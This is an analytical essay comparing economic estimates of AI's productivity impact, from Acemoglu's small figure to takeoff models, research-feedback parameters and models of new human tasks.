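1. About 19.9% of work in the US economy consists of tasks exposed to AI. This comes from ratings of what language models, and software built on them, could do.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of the exposed work within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI saves about 27% of labour costs on a task, the average from one experiment on professional writing and another on customer support. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the total saving is about 14.4%.
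4. 4.6% times 14.4% is 0.66%.

An earlier draft of Acemoglu's paper gave 0.71%, the figure in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks the right decision depends on context, and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. Allowing for harder tasks lowers the estimate to 0.53%. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that AI has to learn much of a profession from use.

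The 23% may be the weakest of these inputs. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a custom system. A firm can use a general language model without building anything, though it may still have to reorganise before it saves money.

### Larger shares and larger savings

Doubling any input doubles the result, but no input can produce a large gain alone. If every exposed task were profitable to automate, the gain would be 2.9%. If every task in the economy were exposed, it would be 3.3%. If AI did its 4.6% of tasks at no cost, it would be 4.6%. Even with two of the three inputs at their maximum, the formula gives at most 23%, or about 2% a year for a decade. The estimate is small because it multiplies three fairly small fractions, so someone who expects rapid growth has to think all three are much too low.

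The formula also becomes less accurate as the inputs grow. The table compares it with an economy that needs all tasks in fixed proportions, where cutting total costs by a fraction *x* lets the same resources produce 1/(1 − *x*) times as much. Fixed proportions give the smallest gain, because being able to switch towards the cheaper tasks would increase it. All the figures are arithmetic calculations.

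| Share of tasks | Cost saving | Gain from Acemoglu's formula | Gain with fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.67% |
| 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 19.9% | 50% | 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 90% | 45% | 82% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 900% |

The formula works well for gains up to about 10%. Its estimate in the last row is far too low, since cutting all costs by 90% would let the economy produce ten times as much. The formula can never give a gain above 100%, whatever AI can do, so it cannot rule out explosive growth. Growth of 30% a year for ten years would require total costs to fall by about 93%, and whether that could happen depends on the inputs.

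Narayanan's account of software engineering gives a reason to expect the saving per task to stay moderate. If AI eliminated the third of the work that consists of execution and left the rest unchanged, it would save 33% of labour costs, not far above Acemoglu's 27%. If all work in the economy eventually followed this pattern, total costs would fall by about 18%, and output would rise by about 22% with fixed proportions, or about 0.65% a year over 30 years. So this formula can easily express a version of the normal-technology view in which AI affects every task but saves a limited amount on each, though that version leaves out the new work that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

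### What critics say the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu describes four ways AI could raise productivity. It could take over more tasks, help people with the tasks they keep, make machines better at tasks they already do, or create new tasks. His calculation covers the first two. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he dismisses the other two without good arguments or evidence.

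The objection about improving machines matters less if AI's share of tasks stays small. Even if AI took over 4.6% of tasks and then became almost free, it would add only about 5% to productivity. The objection matters much more if AI also improves the many tasks that computers did before language models.

New products are a bigger omission. A formula that counts savings on existing tasks gives no credit for a drug or a service that nobody could make before. Acemoglu agrees that new tasks could matter more than automation. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he says that the larger gains would come from AI that lets workers do things they previously could not, and points out that podcasts greatly expanded the demand for news. But when he asks where the new tasks for people will come from, his answer in MIT's article is "I don't think we know those yet". This is a fair reason for not putting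 a number on them. It is a weaker reason for treating the total without them as a forecast, because leaving them out has the same effect as assuming that they will be worth nothing. (He also warns that some new tasks, such as designing better ways to manipulate people online, could raise measured output while making people worse off.)

Faster research could outweigh all the effects in Acemoglu's calculation combined. If AI raised annual productivity growth from 2% to 2.2%, the extra 0.2 percentage points would be about three times his whole estimate. He considers large advances of this sort unlikely within ten years. He may be right, since a discovery can take many years to reach the market, but his formula doesn't support that judgement about timing.

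The inputs are also out of date. The two experiments tested AI from early 2023 or before, and Narayanan says AI was writing most code by 2026. An estimate that holds capability at an early level for ten years will be too low if capability keeps improving, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Another objection, from the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, is that Acemoglu's pessimism about AI seems to contradict a newer paper he wrote with colleagues. The paper finds that places with fewer young workers develop more labour-saving technology and have faster productivity growth. The two findings are compatible, though, because Acemoglu's estimate for AI is also positive. The disagreement is over the size of the gain from automation, and a link between low birth rates and productivity doesn't show how much a language model saves on a given task.

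Acemoglu's main defence is that automating a task is worth little unless the machine is much cheaper or better than the person. He tells Fortune that large gains are possible but "not as easy as sometimes it's presumed", since the cost of fitting AI into a business can use up much of the saving. *AI Economics* (2026), a post comparing two estimates that share a theoretical basis but reach very different totals, gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to wait for client meetings, reviews and court dates. The defence is a good answer to the assumption that widespread use must bring large gains, but it doesn't show that the saving will stay near 14%, which depends on how AI and the firms using it change.

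### Newer estimates

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) lists several similar estimates by other economists. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different values into Acemoglu's framework and compared AI with past technologies. Francesco Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD estimated gains sector by sector. Jonathan Haskel treated AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, and Emma Rockall and colleagues built a model of the wider economy. The right-hand column below compounds each yearly figure over a decade.

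| Estimate | Extra productivity growth a year (percentage points) | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2025) | 0.05 to 0.07 | 0.5% to 0.7% |
| Haskel (2025) | 0.1 to 0.5 | 1% to 5% |
| Filippucci and colleagues (2024) | 0.25 to 0.6 | 3% to 6% |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.68 to 1.3 | 7% to 14% |
| Rockall and colleagues (2025) | 1.4 to 1.7 | 15% to 18% |

The highest estimate is more than 30 times the lowest. Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's own formula to get 0.68, so changing the inputs alone can change the result tenfold. Even the highest estimate would raise growth in the world economy only from about 3% to under 5% a year. An economist can therefore think Acemoglu's estimate is much too low and still expect far less growth than GATE projects.

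Productivity statistics may eventually help narrow the range. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review he updates as new research appears, that a large upward revision to the aggregate data showed signs of gains from AI. If he is right, Acemoglu's estimate is probably too low, because a gain of 0.07% a year would be far too small to notice among ordinary revisions. The Decoder doubts a similar reading of recent growth by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Spending on data centres raises output even if AI makes nobody more productive, and many firms have no reliable measure of how productive their office workers were before they used AI. A month before Imas's update, Acemoglu gave an interview titled *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026). If his estimate is right, we should expect no visible improvement, but several of the higher estimates would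 also be hard to detect after only a few years.

### The same share in a takeoff model

In Acemoglu's calculation, the share of tasks that AI takes over is exogenous, meaning that it is set outside the model and does not depend on computing power. Davidson's model and GATE calculate the share from effective compute, which makes it endogenous. As compute grows in these models, the share is small at first and later becomes large.

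The takeoff models pass quickly through Acemoglu's 4.6% share of tasks. With GATE's default gap of 5.9 orders of magnitude, the share of tasks automated rises from 10% to 100%, or about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. A rise of 4.6 points therefore requires effective compute to double, which takes about seven months at the current trend of five orders of magnitude a decade, once automation has begun. In Davidson's best-guess run, AI's share of cognitive tasks rises from 20% to 100% in five years, so a rise of 4.6 points takes three or four months on average. Investors in Davidson's model start spending much more when AI's share reaches 6%, so the acceleration in that model begins at roughly Acemoglu's share.

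To make GATE's share of automated tasks rise by only 4.6 points in ten years at the current trend, a user would have to widen the gap to about 98 orders of magnitude, but GATE's range only goes up to about 12. A user could instead delay the start of automation. With the highest permitted training requirement, the lowest gap fraction, and the largest training run growing at the current trend, automation would begin after about 13 years. GATE would then show no new automation during Acemoglu's ten years, but all tasks would be automated within about 12 years of the start. A small effect over one decade is therefore compatible with a takeoff in the next. Acemoglu's estimate covers only the first decade, while the normal-technology view also covers the second.

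The cost saving accounts for much of the remaining difference. If AI labour were free and unlimited on 4.6% of tasks, output would rise by between 3.7% and 8.1%, depending on rho, according to the bottleneck formula used earlier for GATE. This is 6 to 12 times Acemoglu's result from the same share of tasks. GATE users can't enter a saving of 14% directly, because the model calculates the cost of AI labour from the price of computing, which keeps falling. Someone who thinks the savings will stay small would need to add a cost that better chips and software do not reduce, such as the cost of checking AI's work.

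### Two futures in one climate model

Ye and colleagues use Acemoglu's number as the basis for one of two possible futures. They added an AI sector to DICE, a model of the economy and the climate that economists use to study carbon taxes, and called the result DICE-AI. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest in AI, and the AI sector's output then raises productivity:

*productivity growth = baseline growth + θ · (extra AI output) · A^(−β)*

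*A* is the level of productivity, θ is the strength of AI's effect, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as productivity rises. The model also represents automation, as a shift of income from workers to the owners of capital caused by AI.

Ye and colleagues run these equations with two groups of settings, one for AI that resembles earlier information technology and one for AI that resembles an industrial revolution.

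| | Like information technology | Like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to match | Productivity 0.265% higher after a decade | Growth speeding up as much as in past revolutions |
| β | 3.1 | 2 |
| Upper limit on capital's share of income | 34% | 40% |
| Growth in output per person in 2100 | 2.1% a year | 4.1% a year |
| Economic gain from AI, as a permanent rise in consumption | 7% | 86% |

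Without the extra AI, growth in 2100 would be 1.8%. Ye and colleagues got the 0.265% by halving Acemoglu's lower figure, both to be cautious and because they model the shift of income towards capital separately. For the faster path, they looked at three past industrial revolutions, which multiplied growth by 2.5, 2.24 and 2.08. They assumed a β of 2 and chose the other values so that growth would rise by a similar multiple.

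The climate results differ just as much. With little action to cut emissions, the slower path adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 and the faster one adds 0.8°C. Choosing the paths by hand is reasonable, because a government planning a carbon tax may want to know what would happen in either case, but it provides no evidence about which path is more likely. Growth of 2.1% is close to an assumption that Ye and colleagues took from Acemoglu's estimate and put into the model, so citing it in support of a slow forecast would mean citing that estimate a second time.

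The exercise shows that the same equations can represent both an AI that changes little and an AI that more than doubles growth if only the parameters change. This range may cover most of the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the internet, which belongs to the slower path, and with electricity, which was part of the second industrial revolution. According to Ye and colleagues, world growth per person rose from 0.54% to 1.20% a year in that period, so a forecaster who takes the electricity comparison seriously might prefer the faster path.

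Neither path comes near a takeoff. On the faster path, output per person grows 4.1% a year and takes about 17 years to double, though Ye and colleagues call this growth "explosive". Growth stays this low partly because the model limits capital's share of income. Workers always receive at least 60% of income on the faster path, so full automation can't happen. A user could raise the limit, but DICE-AI doesn't include effective compute or the share of tasks automated, which could indicate when the limit should rise. It also has no mechanism for moving the economy from one path to the other.

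Foresight alone doesn't explain the large investment in GATE. GATE's planner, who can reach full automation, invests 24% of output in AI in 2025. DICE-AI's planner also looks far ahead, but invests only about 2% of output in AI in 2050 on the slower path with little action on emissions.

A model that calculates automation internally can also give a small effect. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2025) let automation spread through both production and research in a model based on past American growth. Ye and colleagues report that output in this model is still only about 4% higher by 2040. Jones and Tonetti attribute the slow acceleration to "weak links", the tasks that people still do and that hold back the rest. Their model includes the kind of feedback from automation to research that drives Davidson's takeoff, but the feedback takes far longer to have much effect.

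## Slowing the AI research loop

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect this feedback to build up slowly, partly because they think herding, scarce hardware and less open publication limit the speed of AI research.

A modeller can enter some of these limits as numbers. The most important is the return to software research, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research on it doubles.

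### When each improvement comes faster than the last

Suppose that AI does all software research, using a fixed stock of chips. Each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives

*time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2*

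If *r* is 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much work, so twice as many researchers finish it in 0.71 times the time. If *r* is 0.5, it needs four times as much work, so they take twice as long. If *r* is exactly 1, it needs twice as much work, so they take the same time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
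| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months |
| 1.25 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9, 6.9 | 46 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |

When *r* is 2, any number of doublings would fit into 41 months, although real software would reach its physical limits first. An *r* below 1 rules out such runaway progress but still allows a temporary burst of fast progress. If *r* is 0.5 and research becomes eight times as fast when AI takes it over, the first four doublings take 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 months, less than two years in total.

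To express the slow view, a model therefore needs a low *r*, preferably below 1. Davidson's 2023 estimate was about 1.25, and later work has not settled whether the true value is above or below 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude from past progress that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the evidence as imperfect and mixed.

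Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated the size of such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model depends on *r*, how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over, and how far software is from its limits. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

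In reality the stock of chips is growing. If *r* is below 1 and AI does all the software research, effective compute eventually grows 1/(1 − *r*) times as fast as the stock of chips, measured in orders of magnitude a year. An *r* of 0.5 therefore doubles the growth rate. The next table shows how long crossing an effective FLOP gap would take at this faster rate. The times are arithmetic results and assume that AI does all the research from the start of the crossing.

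| *r* | Gap of 4, chips growing 3.3-fold a year | Gap of 4, chips growing 58% a year | Gap of 8, chips growing 58% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 0.25 | 6 years | 15 years | 30 years |
| 0.5 | 4 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.75 | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the 3.3-fold figure, which is Epoch AI's estimate of recent growth in the world's AI chips. Davidson's toy model assumes growth of about 58% at first after wake-up. If chips keep growing at the recent rate, the crossing takes only eight years even if software never improves. A forecaster who wants the crossing to take decades therefore can't rely on *r* alone, and also needs chip growth to slow or the gap to be wide.

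Power, money and local opposition could all slow chip growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local pushback.

Duplicated work also slows the loop. The rounds above left out λ, the parameter that accounts for it in Davidson's model. Setting λ low would express the slow view, and this matters most if AI adds researchers suddenly. With 100 times as many researchers, research would go 25 times as fast if λ is 0.7 but only 2.5 times as fast if λ is 0.2.

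But an *r* estimated from past growth already includes past duplication, so a lower λ makes any acceleration more gradual without affecting whether progress accelerates. Software has to double about 13 times to cross a gap of 4 orders of magnitude without more chips. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, this takes about three and a half years without a penalty for duplicated work and nine years with λ at 0.2, a delay of years rather than decades. Phil Trammell made a related argument in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI automates research.

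### Experiments and training runs

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so research needs computing power as well as labour. If labour can replace computing power, a huge AI workforce could make up for a shortage of chips by designing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. If it can't, the extra researchers will mostly be waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. They looked at how much more computing per employee the companies used in response, and expressed the result as an elasticity of substitution, σ, which is related to the substitution parameter by ρ = 1 − 1/σ. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce computing, but if it is below 1, scarce computing eventually limits research however much labour there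 is.

Their first estimate was 2.58, which means labour can replace computing quite easily. They then measured computing by the number of experiments it could run near the size of the company's largest models. Those models had grown so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as individual calculations became cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

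Suppose computing and labour have equal weight in research, and AI multiplies labour by 100 while computing stays fixed. The gains below are calculated with the standard formula.

| σ | Research effort after 100 times as much labour |
|---|---|
| 0 | No change |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 35 times |

If σ is below 1, the loop dies out on a fixed stock of chips unless new ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider it implausible that ideas get easier to find, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. So a forecaster who chooses a σ below 1 gets a slow loop even with a fairly high *r*, and one of the two published estimates supports that choice.

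Neither estimate is strong evidence. Both rest on only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. The exact fraction makes little difference, but a fraction that changed over time would distort both results. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because the assumption means that every company could always run the same number of near-frontier experiments. That number is one of the two inputs whose changes the method is supposed to explain.

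Researchers might also avoid the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If tests a thousandth of the size of the largest model are informative enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. A one-time gain wouldn't change the long-run result, since the largest models will keep growing. AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

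Small experiments may not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a finding by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms have improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models and 1.5 times for small ones. Some improvements therefore help only developers who also have more computing power for training. In the extreme case, a developer whose computing power stopped growing would eventually get nothing from better algorithms. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to train them. If chips were scarce, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit small models, as many academic laboratories already do.

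Eth and Davidson also note that training an AI system from scratch takes months. Suppose that *r* is 2 and each doubling of software efficiency has to wait for a new three-month training run. Doubling times shorten to three months and then stay there. Crossing a gap of 4 orders of magnitude takes about five years instead of three and a half. For the crossing to take 30 years, doublings would have to average 27 months each. Slower training can prevent an explosion in the strict sense, but it is a weak way to express a forecast of decades. Eth and Davidson think developers could find ways around both this limit and the cost of experiments.

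### The research that people still do

The discussion so far has assumed that AI does all the research. If people still do some of it, their tasks can slow the rest, just as human tasks limit output in GATE. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software. Better software lets the same chips do more AI research, and it reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. Two parameters set the strength of these effects, and expressing the slow-diffusion view means setting both low. The second matters more once AI labour is plentiful, because adding more AI labour then helps little unless the share of human-only tasks falls.

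Under the bottleneck formula from the discussion of GATE, research speed is inversely proportional to the square of the share of tasks done by people, if ρ is −1, AI labour on the automated tasks is unlimited, and people move to the remaining tasks. With *r* at 1.25, each doubling of software needs 1.74 times as much work as the last. Progress therefore accelerates only if each doubling also cuts the human share by at least about a quarter. If it cuts the share by a tenth, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

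The tasks that remain may be the ones that require judgement about what to try. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) assumes that coding is automated first, then "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions, and that an explosion would follow only after that. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so unlike faster coding, it could partly make up for a shortage of chips.

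The model assumes that the value of taste rises exponentially with ability. If it rises by a factor of 3.7 for every three standard deviations of human ability, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would find ideas 50 times as valuable as the median researcher's. If the factor is 1.5, the AI's ideas would be only about 3.4 times as valuable. Nobody has observed a researcher that far above the median, so there is little evidence for choosing between the two values.

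In their April 2026 update, the model's developers put the doubling time of AI's "time horizon" at 4 to 4.5 months. The time horizon is the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A faster trend brings the automation of coding closer, but it is not evidence about the value of better research taste or about whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

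### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by asking how much the whole loop amplifies an improvement. They multiply three numbers:

*strength of the loop = return to research × extra research effort from better AI × improvement in AI from better software*

If the result is above 1, progress in AI accelerates even without more people or chips. The first number has the same role as *r*. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so their estimate is about 1.

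For the third number, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Historically, multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 has added around 6.5 points. The loop can therefore sustain an acceleration if each extra point raises research effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase in engineers' productivity is no more than about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain.

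This supports the slow view, but other published inputs can reverse the result. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that software efficiency grows tenfold a year when he counts every kind of improvement. With the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 instead of 1. The table shows how the strength of the loop would change. It includes gains of 1.4 and 2 times, the range technical workers reported in a survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities.

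| Productivity gain over 16 points | Loop strength, software tripling each year | Loop strength, software growing tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the highest combination exceeds 1, and it requires accepting the engineers' own estimate. But even with a loop of 0.56, any steady growth in outside research inputs would eventually produce about 2.3 times as much software progress as with no loop, close to the 2.5-fold acceleration in Davidson's simulations. The average could also hide a recent increase. If the fourfold gain had all come in the last 8 of the 16 points, it would be about 19% a point, enough to pass the threshold.

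Cunningham and colleagues mention a second way to estimate the middle number, using the share of the research budget that goes to running AI. On their assumptions, the gain per point is that share multiplied by a number between about 0.15 and 0.3. To reach 15%, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers, and with the lowest multiplier even the whole budget would fall just short. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, and the multiplier comes from a 2023 study of older models, so this is only a rough argument for a weak loop.

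The companies' own reports suggest that the share is rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August, which would be about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days.

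*When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also tested Claude on decisions that researchers had faced, and a 2026 model made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Both figures are self-reported. The first measures how much Anthropic uses AI, and more code need not mean more discoveries, particularly if computing for experiments is the bottleneck. The test of research decisions is more relevant because it concerns the judgement that forecasters of slow progress expect to remain human.

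In an experiment outside those companies, METR researchers found sharply diminishing returns when AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished more slowly. The agents' result came from a single run on one small model.

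Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of its own development more than others, which could cause a temporary spurt of progress. Suppose two processes each use half the computing in a training run. If AI eliminated the computing needed for one and couldn't improve the other, the whole run would become only twice as efficient. The published value of *r* might be well above 1 during the spurt and be of little use for predicting the years after it.

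AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues represent this with separate variables for narrow and broad capabilities. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so software could improve explosively without explosive growth in economic output. Broad capabilities may need data that nobody can produce in a laboratory, such as records of how travel-booking agents fail in real use, an example Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. A takeoff model with a single measure of capability would need an extra equation to represent this outcome, but that equation would connect quantities already in the model.

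Two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their estimate makes it reasonable to assume that the loop has been below 1 in the recent past. The normal-technology view requires it to stay below 1 for decades, even as AI gets better at research and companies spend more on using it.

### Crowding into one approach

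Much of the speed-limit claim is a disagreement over the values of parameters already in the models. A hardware shortage means slower chip growth and, if labour can't replace experiments, a σ below 1. Less open publication means that companies repeat one another's work, which lowers λ, and that each has fewer ideas to build on, which lowers *r*. A forecaster can choose values that slow progress for all of these and defend them with published evidence, though the case for slow chip growth is weaker than the case for a weak research loop.

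Herding among researchers is harder to enter as a model input. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, used interviews and computational analysis to study how AI researchers came to concentrate on ever-larger deep learning models. They trace this to a 1980s change in how the field understood scientific progress. In their account, the concentration enabled remarkable achievements but kept researchers from overcoming old problems, such as explaining what a model is doing. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* points to economies of scale and collective choice problems, which can leave a field with less variety than is good for it.

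A low *r* is a poor way to model this herding. Researchers estimate *r* from years when the herding was already happening, and it may even have raised *r*, since everyone could build on the same tools. The shared approach may stop working before AI can do every task. Progress would then be fast until the approach reached its limit and slow until somebody developed an alternative, whereas a low *r* slows progress throughout.

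A user could imitate the limit by capping software efficiency or raising the training requirement, but would have to decide in advance where the approach fails. None of these models has a variable for how many different approaches researchers are exploring, so they can't show how AI would change that number. Thousands of copies of one AI might all favour the same ideas, but cheap AI labour might also let companies try unfashionable ideas that no human researcher would risk a career on. More chips and a higher *r* would speed up the search in either case, but they don't determine which ideas get tried.

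## New kinds of work and the assumption of full automation

In both takeoff models, AI can eventually do every task, and slowing the research loop only delays this. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have moved on to other tasks by then.

### A list with an end

Davidson weights each cognitive task by its economic value in 2020, and enough effective compute lets AI do all of them. *GATE* has a similar set of tasks, ordered from easiest to hardest. Economic incentives in GATE can affect how soon AI takes over each task but not the order, and no new tasks are added. A user can raise the training requirement, but effective compute will exceed any finite requirement unless it stops growing first.

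GATE's option for uncertain investors keeps this end point because Erdil and colleagues mainly want to study the transition to AI that can do everything. Investors in the model can therefore expect a permanent plateau, but one never occurs.

A modeller could remove this restriction fairly easily, because Erdil and colleagues say their framework can accept any function from compute to automation. The earlier bottleneck formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of a true plateau at 30% of tasks. With fixed capital and unlimited AI labour on those tasks, output would rise 1.8 times if ρ is −0.65 and 1.3 times if ρ is −5. Spread over 30 years, those increases amount to growth of about 2% or 0.9% a year, after which AI would add no further growth.

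That would be slow, but it isn't quite what Narayanan and Kapoor predict, because they expect the list itself to change.

Davidson's way of counting tasks allows for new kinds of work. AI could do 100% of tasks, weighted by their 2020 value, while people worked full time on tasks that nobody did in 2020. In a footnote, Davidson acknowledges that the economy has no fixed set of tasks and that AI will help to introduce new ones. He estimates that we may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, yet most adults still work. But his equations leave out new tasks for people, so once AI does every cognitive task in the model, people have no cognitive work left that could limit output.

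The models lack only the tasks that don't exist yet. They include the other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, that a task loses value when a machine does it cheaply. If ρ is below zero, spending shifts towards the tasks that people still do, as Davidson also expects.

### Adding tasks at the far end

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare specifying and overseeing AI to modern factory work. Factory workers once did manual labour and now monitor automated lines, program robots, check quality and respond to breakdowns. They also note that, as anyone who has outsourced software development knows, much of the effort goes into saying exactly what is wanted.

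Their example of truck drivers, taken from Karen Levy, supports a different point. Drivers inspect their trucks twice a day, secure loads, make repairs and deal with paperwork, and Levy expects machines to take over these tasks much later than highway driving. But drivers already do these tasks, so a fixed list with some hard tasks near the end can represent this kind of job.

The best-known model of new tasks is from 2018, by Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo. They number tasks so that people's advantage over machines increases with the number. At any time the economy uses the tasks from *N* − 1 to *N*. Machines do those up to *I* and people do the rest, so the human share of tasks is

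*h = N − I*

Automation raises *I*. The invention of a new task raises *N* and pushes the oldest task out of use. The human share therefore changes at the rate

*dh/dt = dN/dt − dI/dt*

and stays constant if people invent tasks as fast as machines take them over.

Suppose an economy uses 100 tasks, of which machines do 40 and people do 60. Each year, AI takes over the two easiest human tasks, two new tasks appear that only people can do, and the two oldest machine tasks disappear.

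| Year | Original tasks still done by people | New tasks done by people | Human share of current tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| 10 | 40 | 20 | 60% |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 60% |
| 30 | 0 | 60 | 60% |

By year 30, machines do every task on the original list but only 40% of the tasks on an up-to-date list, the same share as always. If each newer task makes a worker 1% more productive than the one before, output per person grows by about 2% a year throughout. So this model can combine the automation of all of today's work with ordinary growth, which neither takeoff model can do.

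The balance is easy to upset. If AI took over four tasks a year and people still invented only two, there would be no human tasks left after 30 years. Acemoglu and Restrepo describe how automation can restore the balance by making labour cheaper, which gives firms more reason to invent new uses for it and less reason to replace it. But this effect may be too weak if machines become so cheap that firms would choose them over workers at almost any wage.

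A takeoff model already calculates how fast AI automates tasks. To include new tasks, a modeler would have to add the rate at which they appear and the effective compute required to automate them. A crude way to do this is to let the training requirement rise over time. If effective compute starts 4 orders of magnitude below a fixed requirement and grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, it reaches the requirement in 10 years. If new tasks raised the requirement by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, it would take 20 years. At 0.3 it would take 40 years, and at 0.4 effective compute would never reach the requirement.

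This arithmetic fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that the goalpost of AGI will keep moving further away. But they don't say how fast it will move, and if AI speeds up its own development, the goalpost has to move faster too to stay ahead.

### How fast new work appears

In *New Frontiers* (2024), the economist David Autor and colleagues traced new job titles in the United States from 1940 to 2018. They found that about 60% of workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. If new jobs replaced old ones at a steady rate, that is about 1.2% of employment a year.

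At that rate, new work could make up for AI taking over 80% of tasks if the process lasted about 68 years. In Davidson's median simulation, AI becomes able to do that share in 2.9 years, more than 20 times as fast. The comparison is rough because job titles are not tasks, but the difference is large. New work could preserve the human share during a slow takeoff, but during a fast one it would have to appear far faster than it ever has in the American record. Claim 4 therefore depends on something else keeping automation slow.

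Autor and colleagues also found that new work tends to come from inventions that complement what workers produce, while new work emerges more slowly in occupations whose tasks are being automated. Their results suggest that automation has reduced demand for labour more since about 1980 than it did before, with no matching increase in the benefit from complementary inventions. So the historical record supports the claim that new work appears, but not that automation reliably creates it. The data also end before generative AI.

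The most relevant evidence about AI itself is still Narayanan's account of software engineering, in which work has shifted towards specification and oversight. However, engineers specified and checked software long before AI could write it, so they may just be spending more time on old tasks, as GATE's default setting allows.

Even if most people end up overseeing AI, growth could be fast. Suppose everyone does this work and output per person is proportional to the amount of AI work one person can oversee. If that amount rises tenfold in 30 years, output per person grows by 8% a year. If it rises tenfold in five years, output per person grows by 58% a year. Growth would stay at 2% a year only if the amount took 35 years to double.

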